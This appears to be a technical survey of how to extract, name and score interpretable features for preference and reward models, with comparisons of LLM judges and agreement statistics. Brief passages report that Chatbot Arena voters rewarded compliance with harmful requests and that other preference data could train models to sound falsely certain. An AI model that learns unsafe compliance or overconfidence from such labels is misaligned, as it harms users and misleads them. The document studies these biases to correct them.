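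Training doesn't use the preference labels, so a developer can use the features to check what a dataset could reveal about people's preferences before paying for any labels. If the two responses in every pair are equally formal, for example, no number of labels will show whether people like formality. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted for four answers with diverse values, and they differed much more in content.

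The labels are first used at this stage, in a logistic regression that estimates how each feature is related to the choice while holding the difference in length fixed. Movva and colleagues applied the procedure to seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments from SHP, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the results are little evidence of how people judge accuracy on such questions.

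The 32 features predicted preferences with an average AUC of 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A black-box reward model with three billion parameters averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 84% of the full embeddings' improvement over guessing and 67% of the black-box model's. That is impressive with only about four features active per pair, but the share of the black-box model's improvement varied widely by dataset, from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 77% on PRISM and 30% on HH-RLHF.

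The HH-RLHF figure seems to reflect a weakness of the method more than of named features generally. Sharma and colleagues' features, which GPT-4 scored by reading the text, nearly matched a black-box model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, though on a different selection of pairs. An autoencoder can only find what the embeddings contain, and a reply's embedding probably contains more information about its topic and style than about whether it is true.

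Movva and colleagues also checked the features against explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active for the same response pair, and 60.4% matched at least one. When the explanations were compared with four randomly chosen inactive features, 33.3% matched at least one. An explanation and a feature counted as a match if they concerned the same property, even if they pointed in opposite directions, so the result supports the choice of features but not the signs of their weights.

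### Preferences that nobody asked for

The strongest preference on Chatbot Arena was against refusals. With length held fixed, refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was largest and found that many involved sexual or otherwise harmful requests, where the voter had picked the response that complied. Avoiding sexual content also lowered a response's chance of winning, by 14 points, and this effect remained after they removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

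They then tested a simple repair by swapping the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and retraining. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Performance on the other questions stayed within the margin of error. The same swap raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 rating points on Chatbot Arena's scale, which shows how much a few annotations can affect a leaderboard.

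HH-RLHF annotators, by contrast, preferred responses that declined violent or illegal requests. They also disliked replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, by 14 points. That may be reasonable when a direct answer exists, but a model trained on this preference could learn to sound sure of everything. Developers often mix such datasets, and it is hard to say what a model learns when the annotators disagree about refusals, jokes and informality.

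A feature can also be real but misleading. On Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that the annotators disliked being lectured about something they hadn't asked about, rather than that they were hostile to environmentalism. One user wanted ideas for a formal outfit and got a reply about renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Another wanted to build a website and was told to consider its environmental impact.

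The autoencoder could not make this distinction because Movva and colleagues gave it only the responses, not the prompts. Adding the prompts had not improved the predictions. If a developer turned "emphasises sustainability" into a rubric item and kept its negative weight, the resulting reward model would penalise environmental advice even when users had asked for it.

### Principles written from the choices

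A more direct approach is to show a language model the preferred and rejected responses and ask why one was preferred. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) does this systematically. In constitutional AI, a model judges responses by written principles. Inverse constitutional AI starts from the judgements and searches for at most n principles that would let a model reproduce as many of them as possible.

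For each pair, a model proposes several principles of the form "select the more polite output". Clustering then removes near-duplicates, a step that *Dataset Featurization* borrowed. The model applies each remaining principle to every pair and chooses the first response, the second or neither. A principle is kept only if it applies to at least 10% of pairs and gets more of them right than wrong. The principles with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect choices form the constitution. Removing both the testing and the filtering lowered performance on every dataset tried, more than any other change did.

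Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with human choices between responses, so that the worse response in each pair counted as the winner. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution, and with 66% when it followed one extracted from 65 reversed pairs. The method can therefore describe preferences that the model doesn't share, which it must do to be useful for finding biases. It will also write a constitution that encourages bad behaviour if the labels reward that behaviour.

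The biases are milder on ordinary data. A principle to select the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the choices it applied to on both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. A principle favouring numbered lists matched over 70% on AlpacaEval and PRISM, though it applied to far fewer pairs. Findeis and colleagues caution that such principles only correlate with the choices and may not be the annotators' reasons.

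The Auto-Rubric method in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests each criterion earlier. A model writes criteria for a single pair, and a judge applies them to that pair. If the judge doesn't pick the response the annotator preferred, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. This makes better criteria on average, but it also gives the model more chances to write criteria that justify a bad label. If an annotator chose a wrong answer for its confident tone, only criteria that favour that answer despite its error will pass.

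The researchers then need a small set of criteria that don't repeat each other. They embed each one and choose the set with the highest coding rate,

C = ½ ln det( I + EᵀE / (ε²m) )

where m is the number of criteria, the columns of E are their embeddings, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance set to 0.5. The determinant measures how much space the embeddings span. If each embedding has length 1, a single criterion gives C = 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves C at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion (one at a right angle) raises it to 1.10. A copy of either one would then lower C to 1.07. The algorithm adds criteria one by one and stops when new ones no longer help. It never asks whether a criterion is important, only whether it is different.

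Xie and colleagues derived about 60 criteria from only 70 preference pairs and grouped them under five headings. With these criteria, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2. A Skywork reward model built on the same model scored 78.20% after training on 26 million pairs. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences reduce to a small number of principles.

The comparison is limited as evidence because Qwen3-8B scored 74.37% with no criteria, so it had most of its ability to judge responses before it was given any of the 70 pairs. The criteria mostly guide how it applies that ability. Another Skywork model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 86.50%. Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses neither the revision loop nor the coding rate, reached 79.73% with the same Qwen judge. The two methods averaged 84.60% and 84.45% over four benchmarks. Xie and colleagues' method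 had a clearer lead with a larger judge, Qwen3-32B, scoring 86.26% against 83.54%.

In both methods, a language model usually decides how to apply the finished list. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, point out that a list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them. For example, one principle may favour the shorter response and another the more detailed one. Using constitutions from Inverse Constitutional AI, they compared a language model's verdicts with a majority vote among the principles, and the two agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. The language model matched the human choices more often than the majority vote did (64.5% against 60.7%), but some of that advantage came from the model's own preferences, which aren't in the list.

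Better principles narrowed the gap between the majority vote and the language model. Clifford and colleagues discarded weak candidates early and had a model rewrite borderline ones using examples where they had worked or failed. The majority vote then reached 64.6% accuracy and the language model 65.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging for preference models with explicit weights, which Findeis and colleagues also suggest as an extension of their method. Such models would show developers how the principles combine and may lose very little accuracy.

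### Checking the names

When a model writes the principle first, its wording defines the feature. Findeis and colleagues and Xie and colleagues test the wording by checking whether a model that applies it reproduces the human choices. A principle can pass that test even if the model interprets it differently from a human reader. Clifford and colleagues had several models apply the same principles to the same pairs. When two models both classed a principle as relevant, they agreed 72% of the time about which response it favoured. Repeated runs of a single model agreed 80.5% of the time, so part of the disagreement between models comes from differences in how they interpret the wording. A principle found with one extractor may need testing again with another.

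An autoencoder gives each feature numerical values but no name, so researchers have to guess what the values mean. Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs with large values for a feature and have it describe the difference, then repeat this with different examples to get five candidate names. For each candidate name, GPT-5-mini labels 300 other pairs according to whether response A, response B or neither fits the name better. The researchers correlate these labels with the feature's actual values and keep the name with the highest correlation. They drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant. They kept 24 of the 32 features on HH-RLHF and 31 on Community Alignment.

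Statistical significance is a fairly weak test of a name. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of around 0.18 would pass, even though the name would account for only about 3% of the variation in the feature. Movva and colleagues report that most names did well, and three outside researchers judged all 47 of the names they reviewed to be clear and 41 to be helpful. But a clear name can still describe its feature poorly, and the paper recommends reading examples across the feature's whole range.

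The gap between a feature's name and its autoencoder values matters most when a developer builds a preference model from the findings. If the model uses the autoencoder's values, an inaccurate name misleads readers but doesn't affect the predictions. If an extractor instead scores new responses from the name, the scores measure what the name describes, and a weight fitted to the original values may no longer be right. *From Weights to Words* (2026) avoids some of this problem by starting with words. In its method, a model gives reasons for choices, condenses them into named dimensions and then scores options on each.

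Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, built a test where the right answers are known. They generated 200 cover letters for a software job with 16 planted features, such as years of experience and education level. They then counted how many planted features each method tracked and how many of those it also named correctly. A method tracked a planted feature if the scores for one of the method's features followed the planted values. GPT-5.4 tracked 13 when it read all the letters at once, and named them all correctly. When several copies read different samples and pooled their suggestions, they tracked 12 and misnamed one.

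In Arnaudo and colleagues' own method, a language model compares letters two at a time and describes how they differ. A statistical model then estimates each letter's feature scores, treating an unmentioned feature as a sign that the two letters are similar on it. This method recovered and correctly named all 16 features, at a cost of $3.45 against $0.26 for the single reading. Wrong names were rare throughout, but years of experience is much easier to name than whatever makes one reply more pleasant than another.

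### Readable features predict less

Wedgwood and colleagues compared five ways of extracting 32 features from embeddings. They used 27,734 pairs of responses from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, but tried to predict the choices of three language model judges: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Besides sparse autoencoders, they tried principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. In the two supervised methods, they trained a neural network to predict the judge's choices, then looked for features inside it. They counted a feature as interpretable if a language model, given only the feature's name, could pick the response that had more of it at a rate well above chance.

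| Method | Interpretable features out of 32 | AUC across the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on differences | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, keeping the 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| PCA inside a trained network | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Sparse autoencoder inside a trained network | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The plain autoencoder's features are much easier to interpret than PCA's, and it predicts almost as well. The supervised methods predict far better, but nearly all their features are hard to name. With current methods, a list of named features will therefore leave out much of what drives these judges. The supervised networks also received the prompts, which the other three methods did not, so the prompts may account for some of their advantage.

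The names that did pass show where the judges differ from people. All three judges favoured responses built around concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embraced uncertainty, while the human annotators tended to prefer the opposite. In legal advice, GPT-5.1 was considerably less favourable than Reddit users towards suggestions such as filing a lawsuit or installing surveillance equipment. These differences matter to anyone who uses a language model to label preference pairs, because features found in those labels will reflect the model's own preferences as well as any human ones it has learned.

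### Found features or written ones

The two approaches are similarly accurate. Arnaudo and colleagues compared them on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. They found 29 features by comparing exchanges in pairs, and separately had a model propose 16 from a short description of the task, without seeing any data. The found features identified the persuasive reply 62.6% of the time and the proposed ones 61.3%, too small a difference to say which is better. Looking at the data doesn't guarantee better features. A third list of 42 features, which GPT-5.4 wrote after reading a sample of exchanges, was right only 59.9% of the time, barely more than the 59.3% from counting words.

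The features found in the data were more varied. When the model scored exchanges in pairs, any 16 of them contained about eight independent dimensions, compared with about four for those proposed blind. Much of the blind list evidently repeated the same few ideas in different words, and a person writing from general knowledge could easily make the same mistake.

The better argument for searching is that it finds features no one would have thought to list. An expert might well list helpfulness and accuracy for Community Alignment, but would be unlikely to think of unrequested advice about sustainability. Some search methods do this better than others. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their method with the top ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 predicted the choices significantly, against 28 of the 50 principles.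 The principles tended to be general, such as answering the question directly, and none captured the preference for unsafe responses on Chatbot Arena, perhaps because models asked to explain choices seem to give respectable reasons.

Developers still have to decide which of these features a reward model should use. Deleting an undesirable feature before fitting the weights may not help, because correlated features can pick up its effect. Developers can instead keep it during fitting and then set its weight to zero, or correct the labels, as Movva and colleagues did with the refusals.

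## Scoring features across a large dataset

Once researchers have chosen the features, the extractor scores every response on each one. Go and colleagues scored 13 features for both responses in 20,000 pairs, which makes 20,000 × 2 × 13 = 520,000 scores per run. Gaebler and colleagues used each of three models to score roughly 26,400 responses on 89 items, which makes about 2.35 million scores per model.

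People can read only a tiny share of the scores, so a poorly worded prompt can spoil many of them before anyone notices. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested language models on labelling tasks typical of business strategy research. They found that changing the prompt's wording or the model could shift the results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

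Much of the evidence below comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). Rao and Callison-Burch gave 5,003 scoring tasks to three fairly cheap language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). They also tested two decision models, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer but write no text. The tasks came from nine sets of human-labelled texts. Two sets had yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly had scales of three to five levels.

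### One feature per call or the whole list

Go et al. and Gaebler et al. both scored one feature per call. This prevents the extractor's score for one feature from influencing its score for the next (a halo effect), but it requires sending the same response once per feature.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested all three language models with a separate call for each criterion and with all of a response's criteria in one prompt. Combining the criteria cut the number of requests from 5,003 to 1,021, but it cut costs by only 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek. In both arrangements, the models reason about each criterion and explain each verdict, and that output accounts for most of the cost. Luna's and DeepSeek's providers also charge less for an opening that many prompts share, which lowers the cost of separate calls. The criterion came before the response in these prompts, so the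 discount almost never covered the response. Someone scoring long responses could put the response first so that the discount applies to it.

Accuracy barely depended on the arrangement. Across three models and nine sets, the whole-list prompt did better in 13 cases, worse in 11 and the same in three. Only two of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and both were gains of about six points on essays by English learners. But these lists averaged between two and ten criteria per response, so the result is weak evidence about a prompt with 89 items.

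A failed request loses more scores when it contains the whole list. With DeepSeek, nine failed requests lost nine scores in the first arrangement, and five failed requests lost 24 scores in the second. Individual scores also changed more between arrangements than between two identical runs, so it is best to use the same arrangement throughout.

### The scale and its wording

Yes-or-no questions are easy to define, but they can't distinguish a small factual error from a large one. A ten-point scale can record that difference if every number is defined, but Go and colleagues defined only 1 and 10. Camuffo and colleagues warn that without concrete descriptions, a model may grade something easier, such as fluency. Gaebler and colleagues describe every level in words, which is practical only on a short scale. A short scale with every level described seems the safest default, although I know of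 no test that isolates the effect of scale length. The sets in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison differ in too many other ways.

Language models can also give lower scores than human raters on a short scale. Human raters put about 25% of their essay scores in the top two of five levels, but none of the three language models put more than about 4% there. Luna matched the human label on 14% of essay scores and Gemini on 30%, while one human rater matched the other on 51%. Adding one level to every model score raised Luna's agreement with the human label to 47% and Gemini's to 60%.

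A constant shift like this would not affect a preference model, because the model uses only the difference between two responses' scores. An extractor that merges several levels into one is harmful, because it gives responses of different quality the same score.

Small changes in wording can substantially affect accuracy. For the yes-or-no criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch added a fixed instruction that defined "met" as the described thing being present in the text. It raised the accuracy of one decision model, Jev, by 10.7 points on chemistry answers, but lowered the accuracy of the other, Perplexity's Decider, by 7.6 points on chatbot replies about health. Among the health criteria, Jev lost the most accuracy on one that a reply meets by containing no harmful inaccuracies. Defining "met" as "present" is confusing for that criterion, though few replies tested it. An instruction shared by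 all features therefore needs checking on each of them, especially those that describe an absence.

### Worked examples

Gaebler and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt for 86 of their 89 items to make grading more accurate and more stable across the three extractors. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the examples, each of which shows a response, the reasoning about it and the correct level.

Rao and Callison-Burch used no examples, but they cite Yancey and colleagues, who found that examples help GPT-4 rate short essays by language learners. They also suggest using sample essays for each level to test why their models graded so low. Examples probably help most when a scale relies on a convention it doesn't state, such as how good an essay must be to earn a 4.

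An extractor may repeat any mistake in the examples across the whole dataset, but a few hundred examples are few enough for a person to check.

### Each response alone or both together

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two responses directly, which avoids inconsistent use of a scale. For 20,000 pairs and 13 features, this takes 260,000 calls instead of the 520,000 needed to score each response separately.

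Much of the saving disappears in practice. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists presentation order as a known influence on such comparisons. Running each comparison in both orders guards against this but brings the total back to 520,000.

A comparison also doesn't score each response separately, and a reward model is often used to choose among many responses. Scoring 16 responses to one prompt individually takes 16 scores per feature, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. Gaebler and colleagues scored each response once and reused the scores under every set of weights they tried. Scoring responses individually is therefore better for a reward model, while comparisons suit a study of why people chose as they did.

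### From token probabilities to an average score

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. With randomness switched off, the program takes the likeliest one and discards the rest. Suppose an extractor gives two responses these probabilities on a ten-point scale:

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | Likeliest score | Average score |
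|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Response B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 7 | 6.7 |

The average for A is 6 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.40 = 7.3. The most likely scores are tied, so they give the regression no useful information, while the averages differ by 0.6. Averages also change less when the probabilities shift slightly. If A's probabilities for 7 and 8 changed to 0.44 and 0.46, its most likely score would change from 7 to 8, but its average would rise only to 7.36.

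To get these probabilities, Maia Polo and colleagues add up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same score, add a small constant, such as 0.01, to each total, and rescale the totals to sum to one. In the example, this moves A to 7.14 and B to 6.59. Every response undergoes the same linear change, so standardising the feature removes it.

The constant matters because the researchers convert the probabilities to an unbounded scale, where a probability of exactly 0 or 1 would give an infinite score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". A rise from 0.50 to 0.59 adds 0.36 to the score, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40, though a plain average would treat the two rises as equal. For scales with more than two levels, they estimate the cutoffs between levels, so the steps can differ in size.

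When an extractor reasons in writing before it scores a reply, the probabilities it gives each score depend on what it wrote. If it has just written that the reply contains two errors, it will put nearly all its probability on a low score, even if it would have noticed only one error on another run. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore have the model reason and answer several times, and count how often each score comes up. They report that reasoning typically gives better judgements, but collecting ten answers per score would increase the number of calls from 520,000 to 5.2 million.

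One result from Rao and Callison-Burch suggests that averaging alone does little for accuracy. Jev can either choose among all the levels or evaluate each level's description separately and average the results. On three-level ratings of dialogue turns, the second method was right 66.7% of the time and the first 56.2%. Most of that gap came from evaluating the levels separately, because the second method was still right 64.6% of the time when it used the most likely level instead of the average. Adding averaging to the first method slightly lowered its accuracy, to 55.4%. But these accuracies were calculated after rounding each average to a whole level, which discards finer differences that a preference model could use.

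### Features that do not apply

Gaebler and colleagues usually score a behaviour as 0 when it had no occasion to arise. This works well for faults, since a response with no occasion for a fault didn't commit it. It works less well for good qualities, because a response that had no chance to show the quality scores the same as one that had the chance and failed.

The extractor can instead answer "not applicable." Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison included a criterion for whether a dialogue system recovers from its errors. Crowdworkers marked 23% of their ratings as not applicable, mostly noting that the system had made no error. Jev chose "not applicable" for 17 of the 25 dialogues and answered "No" for the other eight, and the human labels contradicted it every time. Two features, one for making an error and one for failing to recover from it, would at least make the condition explicit.

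A "not applicable" answer must be converted to a number before a regression can use it. For example, Jev gave no correctness score to the reply "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." Giving such replies the lowest score would penalize them for being polite, but giving them the highest would favor evasive replies over ones that risk a factual claim. A reasonable compromise is to fill in the feature's average score and add a second feature that marks the score as inapplicable. Isley and colleagues used similar markers for missing information in their admissions models.

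### Decision models as extractors

Jev, from the company TypeSafe, and the Decider take all the criteria for a response in one request. The table shows the percentage of scores that matched the human label on five of the nine sets. For these results, the language models scored one criterion per call.

| Texts | Scale | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | Yes or no | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
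| Health replies | Yes or no | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Dialogue turns | 3 levels | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| Assistant replies | 5 levels | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| Learner essays | 5 levels | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 |

Across the nine sets, each decision model had 27 comparisons with a language model. Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four, while the Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and significantly less accurate in five. Against whole-list prompts, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and less accurate in three, and the Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in six. Many of the remaining comparisons had too few texts to rule out a gap of more than five points.

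The Decider's lead on assistant replies is somewhat suspect because its training data included labels from that benchmark. A baseline that did not use the replies scored 60.0% on the same benchmark, higher than everything except the Decider.

The difference in price is much clearer. At the average cost per score that Rao and Callison-Burch recorded, a run of 520,000 scores would cost approximately:

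| Extractor | One feature per call | Whole list per call |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $2,140 | $1,200 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $435 | $354 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $192 | $105 |
| Jev | – | $7 |
| Decider | – | $6 |

Longer responses would cost more. At the measured speeds, Jev would finish in about 50 minutes, Luna and Gemini in roughly a day with one feature per call, and DeepSeek in over a week. Sending more requests at once would shorten these times.

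The two kinds of extractor work very differently but make many of the same mistakes, so combining them may help less than one would hope. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven graded sets and checked how the three language models scored the same texts. Of those 252 answers, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong score, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider's confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. Some of these errors are debatable, because the human raters disagreed with each other on most of the texts behind Jev's confident errors.

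As a result, having a decision model score everything and sending only its uncertain cases to a language model saves money but adds little accuracy. With the three cheap language models as the second stage, the largest gain over the best single model was 2.7 points, even when the uncertainty cutoff was chosen in hindsight. Agreement between two extractors is also weak evidence that a score is right.

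### Failed calls and records

Gaebler and colleagues ran their extractors at temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token. When an extractor refused to grade or returned output the program couldn't read, they retried at temperature 0.7 or with a larger output limit. Gemma 3 12B needed the higher temperature for one score, Qwen3 14B for two, and GPT-OSS 20B for 5,333, about 0.2% of its scores.

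These counts show that nearly every answer had the right format, but they don't measure accuracy, because the program accepts any whole number on the scale. For example, Luna returned a readable answer to all 5,003 tasks, even though it got most of the essay scores wrong.

Failures can still bias a dataset if they are concentrated in certain kinds of responses. An extractor that refuses mainly when a response is harmful will leave gaps where the safety features matter most. Software can also hide failures by recording them as scores. When DeepSeek returned nothing for three yes-or-no tasks, Rao and Callison-Burch's program recorded "not met", and their analysis counted those as real verdicts. Three cases hardly matter, but the same fault could create thousands of false scores in a run of millions.

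To make a run repeatable, researchers should keep:

- the exact model version and the provider that served it, since a name without a date can later point to a different model
- the full prompt, including worked examples and the order of the answer options
- the temperature, reasoning effort and output limit (Luna, for example, only runs at temperature 1)
- the raw output, with any reasoning and probabilities
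- every failed call and retry, with the reason and any changed settings
- whether each answer was new or came from a stored copy, because a repeat run that reads stored answers will agree perfectly with the first

A small trial before the full run can reveal a prompt that gives unstable scores. Camuffo and colleagues recommend varying the prompt and the model and repeating each combination of the two. A trial with 500 responses, 13 features, three prompts, two models and three repeats would produce 117,000 scores, less than a quarter of the number in the full run.

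## Checking whether the scores are consistent and correct

An extractor can return a readable score for every response in a dataset even when most of those scores are wrong. Researchers can test the scores in four ways: by repeating the same call, rewording the prompt, switching to a different model, and comparing the scores with people's. Only the last test needs human labels, so it makes sense to run it after a feature has passed the other three.

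### What each check can show

Repeating a call measures how much a score varies when the request stays the same. Low variation means that one call per response is probably enough, but not that the score is right. The amount of variation also depends heavily on the temperature setting. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, three times each, at a temperature of 0.7. When 11 of the models graded a subset again at temperature 0, between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats disappeared. Average scores moved by at most nine points out of 1,000, so a model that graded too harshly at one setting was about as harsh at the other.

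Rewording the prompt tests whether a score depends on incidental details of the wording. If the score stays about the same, the extractor is probably measuring the same thing each time, but that may not be the intended feature. For example, an extractor could score curt replies too low on factuality under every wording.

Repeating the scoring with another model shows whether the written definition is clear enough for two models to apply it the same way. It can't rule out mistakes that both models make, which are common.

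Comparing an extractor's scores with people's judgements is the most direct test of validity, but people make mistakes too. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed factual errors in assertive text, and an extractor that matched them perfectly would miss those errors too. Disagreement between people also limits how closely any extractor can match them. If two people agree on 70% of yes-or-no judgements, an extractor can match only one of them on the remaining 30%, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 85%.

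### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose two raters each read 1,000 responses and mark a feature as present in 5% of them, with these results:

| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A does not | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 920 responses, or 92%. But two raters who marked 5% of responses at random would both mark 0.25% of them and both skip 90.25%, so they would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieve:

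κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In this example it is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. It is so low because B marked only ten of the 50 responses that A marked, as the table shows. An extractor that never marked the feature would agree with A on 95% of responses, but its kappa would be 0.

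Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation cover cases that basic kappa does not. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, and it can count a gap of four points as worse than a gap of one. The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, and is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the responses. It is higher for an average of several raters than for one, so researchers should report which of the two they used.

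Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, show how much measured agreement can depend on the statistic used. They had six language models judge whether answers to 200 medical cases met about 2,400 criteria written for those cases. On the same judgements, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.999 and the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.439. The alpha suggests that the models are interchangeable, even though the kappa suggests that they often disagree. Agreement also varied widely by model, with kappa against GPT-4.1 ranging from 0.235 to 0.653 across the other five.

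Wang and colleagues attribute the extreme alpha of 0.999 to imbalanced labels and recommend kappa as the more cautious measure. But the standard alpha also corrects for chance, so imbalance should not push it towards 1. In the two-rater example, alpha is 0.16, the same as kappa. The 0.999 therefore probably reflects a different calculation and is not reliable evidence of near-perfect agreement.

The intraclass correlation for each case's total score was 0.553 for a single model and 0.881 for the average of all six. The two are consistent with each other, because averaging k raters with single-rater reliability r gives

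r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

and 6 × 0.553 / (1 + 5 × 0.553) is 0.881. Neither figure says much about any one criterion, since errors on a dozen criteria can cancel in the total. A preference model gives each feature its own weight, so the agreement on individual features is what matters.

### Narrow items with a written answer

Agreement can be very high when an item describes something specific that a grader can look for. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on software engineering tasks and grades part of the work against yes-or-no checklists. For some items, the grader checks whether code that a change made obsolete is gone. The grader only has to decide whether the work matches the description, not whether that is desirable. Three experts reviewed the items beforehand, and the researchers removed any that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous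 or over-prescriptive.

Claude Opus 4.5 graded 510 of these items five times, and all five verdicts agreed on all but four items (99.2% agreement). Average kappa between repeats was 0.983. Three different models agreed with each other less, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.84. On a set of 200 gradings, kappa with human graders was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) reports similar results on a larger scale. AI systems read early design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes and list the flaws and the changes they would make. The rubric contains the points each project's own reviewers raised. Three models each judged all 39,698 items three times, giving nine verdicts per item. Pairs of verdicts on the same item agreed 94% of the time, and all nine agreed on 86% of items. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.836.

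The 94% agreement figure combines repeated verdicts from the same model with verdicts from different models. Nine verdicts form 36 pairs, and in nine of those pairs both verdicts come from the same model. Even if every model had agreed perfectly with itself, agreement between different models would still be about 92%. Two people also graded 852 of the items and agreed on 89.6% of them, while a single model verdict agreed with a person's on 89.9%. On the 763 items where the two people agreed, the majority of the nine verdicts matched theirs 95.8% of the time.

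These results are very good, but the graders had an easier job than most extractors. Each item was written for a particular task and stated what a good answer should contain, so the grader mostly had to check whether the response contained it. Preference models need features that apply to every response, and an extractor scoring "is factually correct" usually has no reference answer. Supplying one, or turning a general feature into questions about the particular prompt, should improve agreement.

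### Broad qualities

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven models on more general qualities. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the quality of a response takes the place of ability, and four versions of the prompt take the place of questions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The probability that a response of quality θ gets at least score k is

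P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − β_k))

where β_k is the quality at which a response is as likely as not to reach that score, and α says how sharply the prompt separates good responses from bad ones. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β values, but all four share one θ per response.

The model gives a reliability figure, which is the variation in estimated quality between responses divided by the sum of that variation and the average uncertainty of the estimates. Choi and colleagues follow a convention in psychology and call reliability above 0.7 acceptable. For "understandability", a yes-or-no judgement about replies in a conversation, reliability ranged from 0.34 to 0.53 across the seven models.

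A model can have low reliability on this measure even if it doesn't keep changing its answers. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and an extractor gives the same answer under all four prompts, with a sharp cutoff between yes and no. Its reliability would be about 0.64 if half the replies got a "yes", but only 0.34 if nine in ten did, because most replies would then have the same score. (Softer cutoffs raise both figures.) Qwen3-30B was among the most stable models in the study when the prompt changed, yet its reliability was only 0.53. If nearly every reply is understandable, a yes-or-no score for understandability is little help in predicting which of two replies people will prefer, however consistently a model assigns it.

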